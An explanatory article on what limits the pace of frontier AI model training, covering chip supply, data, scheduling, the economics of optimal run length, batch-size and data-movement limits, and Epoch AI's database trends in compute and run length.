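# What limits the pace of frontier model training: compute supply, data quality and training run scheduling

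## What a frontier training run consists of and what can hold it up

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is a neural network that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. To train it, developers feed it text in units called tokens (about three quarters of an English word each), compare its predictions with what actually followed, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, often Nvidia graphics processors. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, from the first adjustment to the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

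The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. That growth suggests that chip supply sets the pace, but a new model can also be late because of its developer's decisions about when to start the run, how long to continue it, what data to use and when to release the result. Outsiders find it hard to tell which of these caused a delay because the leading companies publish little about how they train.

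### From plan to release

The fullest accounts of training runs come from open projects some way behind the frontier. One is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six models built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 24 billion of its about 375 billion parameters on any one token.

Work on a model like this begins with small experiments. Most of the computation goes into one long stage, pretraining, so the team settled the main choices for it in advance on miniature models. One was the batch size, the number of tokens the network reads between adjustments. The team first aimed for 67 million, close to what the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used for a similar amount of text. It then tried two batch sizes on miniature models of three widths, with nine learning rates for each combination, for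 a total of 54 settings. Halving the batch lowered the final training error by 3 to 5 percent. The gain on text outside the training set was smaller and vanished at one width, but the team still halved the batch for the large model. At the frontier, these preliminary runs are themselves large. *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood's page of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, quotes a member of the model's training team on "a number of very large de-risking runs".

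Data preparation goes on at the same time. The K2 Team collected web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and had other models write about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Generating the synthetic text takes chips too, but the work splits into many separate jobs that can run whenever chips are free.

Pretraining is harder to split up because the chips have to exchange results at every step, so it needs a large, tightly connected block of them from start to finish. The K2 team trained its model on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, the second with a revised mix of data, and went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, mostly after a sudden jump in the error. It then used another 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective material: long documents, worked reasoning, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. These stages produce a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs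 more work before people can use it.

In post-training, the K2 Team made five copies of the base model and trained each on one kind of task, such as search or scientific reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Merging the five copies took a few minutes. Tests then showed gaps in the merged model's abilities, which the team filled with a round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. These steps took 13.3 days of running time. The team then prepared the model for efficient use, checked its safety and released it. The published timeline leaves out the time between stages, when the team prepared data, ran further tests and waited in a queue for computers shared with other work.

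*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. It took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished model. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, first on 512 chips and then on all 1,024. Post-training took the other nine, much of them spent on repeated runs and technical problems. The team tried four learning rates side by side because theory gave little guidance. A set of runs that should have taken 18 hours took days because the cluster was unstable, and reinforcement learning lost at least a day to similar problems. The 56 days exclude the time spent developing the recipe, which the team had worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

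A training stage's share of chip-hours can differ a good deal from its share of calendar time. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller model, reports a total of about 250,000 chip-hours, of which pretraining used about 235,000 and post-training 4,000. The stage between them used 12,000 chip-hours but occupied 64 chips for a week.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until recently, most language models received about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. Post-training grew quickly after developers learned, around September 2024, to train models to reason at length before answering. By late 2025 the two stages were becoming comparable in cost, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Frontier post-training therefore competes with pretraining for the big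 clusters, although reinforcement learning can run on scattered chips more easily than pretraining can.

Safety testing and release preparation mostly need calendar time. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released it the following February. During those months, the cluster can already be training the next model. The people who prepare data and run small experiments can start on the next model even before the current run ends. The steps for a single model follow a stricter order, because post-training starts from a base model and the last safety tests need the finished model. Training can also continue after a release. The Olmo team extended its best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 chips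 and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

### How much computing a run takes

The total arithmetic in a run, its training compute, is a count of single operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation. A simple identity ties it to the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the FLOP per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilization is the share of it that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so utilization in large runs is usually 30 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills its database of models.

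GPT-4 is the standard historical example, though OpenAI never published the numbers. Its technical paper withheld the hardware and the training compute on grounds of competition and safety, in a passage that LifeArchitect's reference page *GPT-4* reproduces. The figures in circulation go back to a leak published in 2023 by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online copy of them, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips (the generation before the H100) for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilization. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. With a third of that speed and 95 days of 86,400 seconds each:

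25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × ⅓ × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The ends of the leaked ranges put GPT-4's training compute at 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a narrow spread that makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Later accounts repeat the same leak, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Epoch AI classes its own GPT-4 estimate as "Speculative", meaning the true value may be up to 31 times higher or lower. The estimate is still useful for comparison. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of this size each month.

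Doubling the number of chips halves training time if utilization stays the same, but utilization often falls because larger clusters fail more often. Part of GPT-4's low utilization came from failures that forced OpenAI to restart from checkpoints.

A second formula reaches the same total from the side of the model:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters active on each token count. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on an earlier Olmo model, traces the rule to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, compared the rule's result with a detailed count for Meta's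 Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6 percent. Estimates from hardware differ more from the rule, by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models.

Olmo 3 shows where such a gap can come from. Multiplying six by 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware identity gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴, using the chips and days of the main pretraining stage and a reported utilization of 41 percent. That estimate applies 41 percent to the whole stage, but the figure describes only the periods when the run was going well. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, processing the training text should have taken about 32,500 chip-days, but the stage took about 40,700. Roughly a fifth of the chip time went to crashes, restarts and slow running.

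Because the factor of six is fixed, a developer can use more pretraining compute only by training a larger model, using more tokens or both. The K2 model comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and The Decoder, a German AI news site, reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro therefore took about four and a half times as much compute as K2, with slightly more than twice the active parameters and slightly more than twice the tokens. Another fivefold increase in compute, the average growth in one year, would require 165 trillion tokens if the model stayed the same size. If the increase were split evenly between model size and text, it would require about 74 trillion tokens and 110 billion active parameters, and each answer would cost more than twice as much to produce. A developer can also repeat its text,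 but repeated text may be worth less than new text.

### Chips, data and a place in the queue

A shortage of chips and a shortage of data look much the same from outside, because no new model appears in either case, but they need different remedies.

Compute is the limit if extra chips would bring the next model sooner or make it better. According to one of the GPT-4.5 researchers whom Lockwood quotes, this was largely OpenAI's situation up to and including GPT-4. The location of the chips also matters. No single cluster was large enough for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several and changed its training software to do so.

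Data is the limit when extra chips would add little without better data. The same researcher said the team was "much more data bound" from GPT-4.5 onward, at least for some kinds of data. Besides ordinary text, the shortage can also be of difficult tasks with answers that a program can check, which post-training uses up and people need time to design.

Scheduling limits the pace of training when the chips and data exist but the developer has committed the chips to an earlier run, to experiments or to serving users. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, gave an example to the publication Transformer. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the training compute of GPT-4, would have tied up around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to answer users and run experiments. Josh You called that choice "pretty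 irresponsible". The arithmetic roughly supports his estimate but gives a higher number, about 320,000 H100s for 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

Transformer's article treats this episode as a shortage of chips. Extra chips would certainly have helped, but new hardware relieves a scheduling limit as well as a compute limit, so that doesn't distinguish the two. The difference is what the developer could do without buying anything. OpenAI could have started the run by cancelling experiments or turning users away, whereas a developer under a pure compute limit could give the run every chip it owns and still fall short.

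These limits affect one another. Chips used to generate synthetic data, such as the K2 Team's 10 trillion tokens, are unavailable for training. More compute for pretraining raises the demand for text, and a larger model makes each post-training experiment slower and more expensive. Epoch AI sees all of these pressures in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after a final run that was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. It thinks OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have required data it didn't have, or more experiments than it had the chips or time to run, while competitors were pressing it to release something. OpenAI's total computing budget for research and development, including final runs, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The explanation is an outsider's inference and the budget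 figures rest on press reports, but if it is roughly right, it is hard to single out one limit that held up GPT-5.

What limits a run also varies by company and date. In 2025 only one site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, seemed large enough to do a 10²⁷ FLOP run without linking several data centres. By November 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40 percent utilization, it could finish in about 19 days the run that would have taken half of OpenAI's chips three months. Whether chips still limit training there depends on how much larger a run its owner now wants and whether the owner has enough data for it.

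## The theory of run length: when starting later beats training longer

A developer with enough chips and text still has to decide how long to train. Each extra day adds compute, but the developer usually settles the network's design, the training software and most of the hardware before the first step, so a year-long run ends with year-old methods. If chips and methods improve quickly, a rival can start later and finish on the same day with a better model. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) turned this tradeoff into a formula for the longest run that makes economic sense. They have corrected and extended the report several times since Epoch AI published it, and later estimates use newer numbers in the same formula.

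### The basic trade-off

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and a fixed deadline, T. It picks a start date, S, spends all the money on chips that day and trains until the deadline. The price-performance of the chips on sale, meaning the FLOP per second that a dollar buys, grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

Here H₀ is the price-performance today and g is its growth rate per year. By the deadline, each dollar has produced this much compute:

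F = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the best start date, differentiate F with respect to S and set the result to zero:

H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The bracket has to be zero, so the best run length, L = T − S, is

L = 1/g

The size of the budget and the date of the deadline drop out, and only the rate of improvement matters.

Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that the price-performance of graphics processors doubles every 2.46 years. That makes g = ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.28 per year, and the best run length about 3.6 years. Waiting a month buys chips that are about 2.4 percent better for the money, but takes a month from the training time. In a one-year run, that month is 8 percent of the training time, so the loss outweighs the gain. In a five-year run it is only 1.7 percent, so starting later is better. The gain and the loss are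 equal at about 3.6 years.

A developer loses little by choosing a run length somewhat off the optimum. F is proportional to L × e^(−gL), so a run half the best length still gets 82 percent of the maximum compute, and a run twice the best length gets 74 percent. A run four times the best length gets only 20 percent, so the developer wastes most of the money.

### Better methods and growing budgets

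Waiting also brings better methods. The best measurement Sevilla and colleagues could find in 2022 came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years. As a continuous rate, that is ln 44 / 7 = 0.54 per year. Because the gains multiply, their growth rates add, and the best run length becomes 1 / (0.28 + 0.54), or 1.2 years. The report's headline claim that large runs will probably last less than 14 to 15 months comes from this case.

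The compute in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 per year. Better chips accounted for 0.28 of that and rising spending for the other 1.03. If a developer that waits can also spend more, the best run length falls to 9.1 months counting only hardware and budgets, and to 6.5 months counting better methods too. The report's conclusion still includes a lower bound of 2.5 months, which comes from a calculation that the team corrected in June 2023.

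These shorter figures assume that a developer can't add chips to a run once it has begun. In principle it can, by saving a checkpoint and resuming on a larger cluster. Growing budgets then give no reason to wait, because money that arrives later can buy chips that join the run later. The first purchase contributes compute equal to the money available at the start × H(S) × (T − S), and each later purchase adds its own money × the price-performance on that day × the time left. When Sevilla and colleagues differentiated the total, the growth rate of the budget cancelled out, and the best length went back to 1/g for hardware alone, or 3.6 years.

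New methods are harder to add than new chips. In May 2026 the team published a further case, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which chips can join the run but the methods stay as they were on the first day. Write h, s and b for the growth rates of hardware, software and budgets, and k for h + b. The best length then satisfies

(1 + s/k) × hL + (sb/k²) × (e^(kL) − 1) = 1

No simple formula gives L, but solving for it numerically with the 2022 growth rates gives 10.2 months. That compares with about 14 months (1.2 years) when hardware and software improve but the budget is fixed. When the cluster keeps growing during the run, most of the compute comes late, so starting later gives up only the months with the least compute and applies newer methods to the rest of the run.

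| What improves over time | Can new chips join mid-run? | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues regard all of these as upper limits. Uneven progress is a reason not to commit money to long projects, and breakdowns make long runs hard to sustain.

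### What newer growth rates imply

The 2022 figure for better methods came from image recognition, and its replacement makes a large difference. In July 2025, Epoch AI repeated the calculation with hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and training methods for language models improving threefold. The formula needs continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of these numbers:

ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 per year

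1 / 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI gives a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit on run length. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how fast methods improve, which could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, the formula gives a limit of 12 months when methods improve twofold and less than 6 months when they improve sixfold. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the longest will reach the limit around 2027.

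Epoch AI left budgets out of this version because it thinks engineers can add newly bought chips to a run that is under way. It kept hardware in because money spent on chips today could buy better ones later. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, put budgets back. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used growth of 1.37-fold a year for hardware, threefold for methods and 3.5-fold for spending on frontier training:

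ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5 = 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.67 per year

1 / 2.67 = 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

The 8.6- and 4.5-month figures differ almost entirely because they rest on different assumptions about whether a developer has to wait to use next year's money. If chips can be added mid-run, Rahman's three rates should go into DeLorenzo's equation instead, which gives about 6.3 months.

The rate at which methods improve is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. If the rate were fourfold rather than threefold, Epoch AI's run length of 8.6 months would fall to 7.1.

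All of these calculations wrongly assume that a developer must restart training to benefit from each improvement in methods. A team can change the data or the learning rate during a run, as the K2 Team did with its data mix, but a new network design generally requires a restart. Only improvements that can't be added during a run are a reason to delay it, so using the full threefold rate underestimates the best run length. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the yearly gain comes from each kind of improvement.

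### What past runs show

The formula describes a developer that wants the most compute per dollar by a given date. In 2023 a student working with Epoch AI researchers checked whether developers had behaved that way. The combined records covered 746 models, but most lacked a run length, and only 95 were usable for most of the comparisons.

The longest training run had lasted six months, in 2019. That ruled out the shortest limit proposed at the time, 5.4 months, and was consistent with the others. But it is weak support for the theory, because small budgets, unreliable clusters or impatience would also have kept runs to six months or less.

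The hardware results were more telling. The average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier and got roughly half the compute per dollar of the best chip on sale. If developers had been weighing longer training against waiting for better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have used worse hardware, because they had started earlier. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which the data included just four runs. Looking only at runs of more than 100 hours, or of more than 10²⁰ FLOP, made little difference. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, also said they didn't plan around future chips or methods because both were too hard to predict.

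This is good evidence that most developers weren't using the formula, even informally. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP is about 1/200,000 of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and a research group that trains on chips it already has is in a different position from a company that orders a new cluster for each generation of models.

Two of the model's assumptions help explain the mismatch. First, it assumes that chips improve smoothly, but a new generation arrives every one to two years, so postponing a run by a month usually brings no better hardware. Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated this and expected it to shift the best run length by a few months at most. The second assumption is a more serious problem. The formula assigns the whole price of the chips to a single run, although the developer goes on using them for the next model,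 for experiments or for serving users. The run's real cost is only that of the chip time it uses, so buying chips shortly before a deadline is much less wasteful than the formula implies.

Sevilla and colleagues also answered the objection that real developers have no fixed deadline. They argued that many companies start runs at different times, and that the largest model in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length, even if no company calculated that length. This would work well with many competitors of equal means. But there are only a few at the frontier, and the optimum is so broad that a company whose run is half the best length can make up the difference by spending 22 percent more. Such competition would eliminate three-year runs but would give companies little reason to prefer four months to eight, or eight to four.

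Sevilla later conceded part of the criticism. He thought that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see as training continues against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But he still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and methods kept improving at recent rates. With Epoch AI's 8.6-month optimum, a one-year run gets 94 percent of the best possible result and a two-year run gets 47 percent, which supports a soft limit of about a year.

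### Long and short runs on a growing fleet

A large developer usually owns a growing fleet of chips and must decide how many months of the fleet's output to put into one model, rather than when to spend a fixed sum. The following example uses round numbers for illustration and is not a published estimate.

Suppose the fleet's computing power triples every year and every new chip joins the run as soon as it arrives. The run keeps the recipe it started with, meaning the network's design and the training methods, while the best available recipe triples in efficiency each year. Let g be the growth rate of the fleet's computing power and s that of recipe efficiency, so both equal ln 3, or about 1.10 per year. The goal is to maximise effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better recipes.

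Adding up the fleet's output over a run of length L gives an amount proportional to (1 − e^(−gL)) / g. The recipe is L years old at the deadline, which reduces its value by a factor of e^(−sL). Effective compute at the deadline is therefore proportional to

e^(−sL) × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g

The best length is ln(1 + g/s) / g, which here is ln 2 / ln 3 of a year, or 7.6 months.

| Run length | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
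|---|---|
| 1 month | 32% |
| 3 months | 73% |
| 6 months | 98% |
| 7.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 89% |
| 24 months | 40% |

Among runs that end on the same day, a six-month run yields about a third more effective compute than a three-month run and about a tenth more than a twelve-month run. Both differences are small compared with the general rate of progress. With the fleet and the recipes each tripling every year, the effective compute of a run of any given length grows ninefold a year, so the three-month run could match the six-month one by starting and ending about seven weeks later. The twelve-month run would need to shift by only about two weeks.

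The three-month run also leaves the fleet free for the three months before it starts, which the developer could use to train another model or run experiments that produce better recipes. In the example, recipes improve regardless of how the chips are used. But a developer that gave its whole fleet to one long run would have no chips left to improve the recipe for the next, which is another reason to prefer runs shorter than the table suggests.

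The best run length depends little on how fast the compute fleet grows. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and adding capacity takes longer as clusters get larger. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The best length is 8.2 months at 2.2-fold growth and 7.9 months at 2.5-fold. How fast training recipes improve matters more. If they get twice as efficient each year, the best length is 10.4 months, and if they get six times as efficient, it is 5.2 months. If recipes triple in efficiency each year but half of that growth rate comes from changes a team can make during a run, the best length is about 10 months.

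### Why more chips cannot replace time

All the calculations so far treat chips and time as interchangeable. If they fully were, a developer that rents its chips could wait until the day before the deadline and then rent an enormous number of them. Sevilla and colleagues noted that renters do have an incentive to start later and use more chips. But renters can't shorten a run indefinitely, because parts of training have to happen in order. Each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one, and within each adjustment the text has to pass through the network's layers one after another.

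The simplest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch, which is the text the network processes between adjustments to its parameters. Each chip processes a share of the batch, and the results are averaged. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which way to adjust the parameters, so training takes fewer adjustments. But once the estimate is fairly accurate, adding more text to the batch helps little. The batch size at which this happens is called the critical batch size.

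Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured it by training hundreds of models, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters, at the chip company Cerebras Systems. They trained models with different batch sizes and calculated how much text each needed to reach the same error. The results fit a pair of simple relations, where B is the batch size and B* is the critical batch size:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B*)

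adjustments needed = minimum adjustments × (1 + B*/B)

When the batch is well below the critical size, B*, adding chips is an efficient way to shorten training. Doubling the batch from a tenth of B* to a fifth takes 9 percent more text and cuts the number of adjustments by 45 percent. Doubling it from B* takes 50 percent more text and cuts the adjustments by only 25 percent. Training always needs a minimum number of adjustments, however large the batch.

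Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the size of the model. A run on 100 times as much text can therefore use batches about 10 times as large, but it also needs about 10 times as many adjustments. They point out that training a smaller model on more text can save time, because each adjustment is quicker and the critical batch size is higher. A developer already short of text can't easily do this.

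Moving data within and between chips sets another limit. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. To keep from idling, it has to reuse each number it fetches many times, which it can do when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, about 900 by 900. If engineers spread the same model over more chips, each chip gets smaller blocks and spends more time waiting for data from its memory and results from other chips.

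Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how large a three-month run could get before these delays became serious in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). With H100s in standard clusters, utilization began to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for an ordinary network and 7 × 10²⁸ for a mixture of experts. Beyond those sizes, extra chips still help, but each contributes less. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips can finish the run in three months.

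The upper figure follows from the shortest time a parameter update can take. A matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, however little work each chip does. In a network of 100 blocks, each update needs at least 400 multiplications in sequence, so it takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has time for at most about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

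The calculation also shows that the most compute a run can use grows with the square of its length, because a run twice as long has room for twice as much text and a model twice as large. The lower threshold, where utilization starts to fall, scales the same way, and this matters for runs that are possible today. xAI's Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 days. That much compute is only a twentieth of the threshold for a three-month run, but the threshold for a 19-day run is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer doing the same run in 19 days on a standard cluster of H100s would therefore be near the point where shortening it further wastes chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the three-month threshold would rise twentyfold if every H100 in a cluster could communicate as fast as those within a single server.

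Their estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, mostly because nobody knows how large batches can get in frontier runs. They assumed that the usable batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek had published measurements closer to a cube root, which would raise the threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far more than anyone could pay for. A newer result from Bergsma and colleagues falls in between, implying growth at about the fourth root of compute if developers increase text and model size in equal proportion. The original threshold is then probably too low, although these measurements come from models far smaller than those at the frontier. The simulation also leaves out broken chips, which would lower the threshold.

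Both studies assume that the developer has enough fresh text. Large batches do more harm when the developer has to repeat text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same billion tokens. The best batch size was about 260,000 tokens, a third or less of what the usual formulas recommend for that amount of compute. With larger batches, the models learned the training text well but did worse on new text, probably because the randomness in small batches discourages memorisation. Repetition also stayed useful for longer with small batches. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 20 passes through the text, compared with 8 when the batch was eight times as large.

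More chips could therefore make the result worse. When time was short, Min got the best 1.5-billion-parameter model with a large batch on 64 chips. With a deadline four times as long, a small batch on 16 chips produced a better one. Min then extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text. Getting nearly all the benefit of that text would take 214 passes and 340 million adjustments, or 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Splitting the model across eight times as many chips would speed up each adjustment and cut this to about six years, but splitting it further would not help. Min offers these numbers only as an illustration, because they extrapolate from small models trained on thousands of times less text. In the experiments, more text also allowed larger batches. Still, a developer that runs out of fresh text may also need more time, however many chips it owns.

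Reinforcement learning has its own sequential steps, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a 96-layer network that, in pretraining, processes all 32,768 tokens of a passage at once, in 96 sequential steps. Writing a passage of that length takes the same network more than 3 million sequential steps, because it produces one token at a time. The example is about text generation in general, but it applies equally to attempts at a task. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel, and extra chips increase that number, but they don't make a single long attempt much faster. Each round of reinforcement learning therefore takes longer as the tasks get longer.

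## Databases of past training runs: growth in compute and in run length

Most of what outsiders know about how long training runs last comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models. The database covers more than 3,700 models, the earliest from 1950, and was last updated on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Entries include a model's training compute, parameters, training text, chips and run length where Epoch AI can find or estimate them. For the leading companies' models, these are mostly estimates.

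### How Epoch AI estimates compute

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to calculate compute from parameters and tokens, because this requires no guess about utilization. When only the hardware is public, it uses the chips and training time. For example, OpenAI said only that training the largest version of ImageGPT, its 2020 image model, took roughly 2,500 days on V100s, the chips that came before the A100. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and 30 percent utilization, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

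Leading companies often publish neither kind of detail. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true compute of several open models and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they spend on each answer.

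Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely depending on the method. Its benchmark performance suggests 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI's estimates of its cluster and run length imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization. That is about two to nine times as much.

Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Nineteen came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI had no high-precision estimate for any of those nineteen, and no numerical estimate at all for eight of them. It included the eight because they performed so well, and their developers had so many chips, that a smaller run seemed unlikely. The high-precision estimates were mostly for models from Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Chinese companies.

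Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the guide to its database, defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. For trends in language models, Epoch AI usually narrows this to the top five. Both definitions are based only on compute, so they exclude very capable models trained with too little compute to rank.

### Growth in compute

For the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the total increase among the top five is about 10,000-fold. In May 2024, Epoch AI had measured the growth in several other ways:

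| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models of all kinds | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at release, all kinds | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at release, all kinds | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

A notable model is one that improved on the best result in its field, was highly cited, was historically important or was widely used. The growth rates agree fairly well, but they depend on whether a few unusual models are included. The 4.2-fold figure excludes two versions of DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, which used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold.

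Epoch AI tentatively suggests that compute growth slowed around 2018 because researchers had finished catching up. Before then, they had been using far less compute than they could have, and they scaled up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to get. If this is right, compute supply became the limit around 2018.

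Epoch AI also tested the trend by extrapolating from GPT-3, which came out in May 2020 and took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the record model in March 2023 would have used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The same calculation gives between 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, when the largest known model was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The record therefore grew about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, near the bottom of the interval for the top five.

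### Run length has grown less steadily

Epoch AI estimates that run length for the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 language models that were among the five largest at publication and had a known or estimated training time. Among notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI found growth of 1.2-fold a year.

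The date at which the 1.4-fold trend meets the nine-month limit, May 2027, has a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The projection assumes steady growth, but the published list of run lengths suggests that growth stopped some time ago. The list has six models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
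| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

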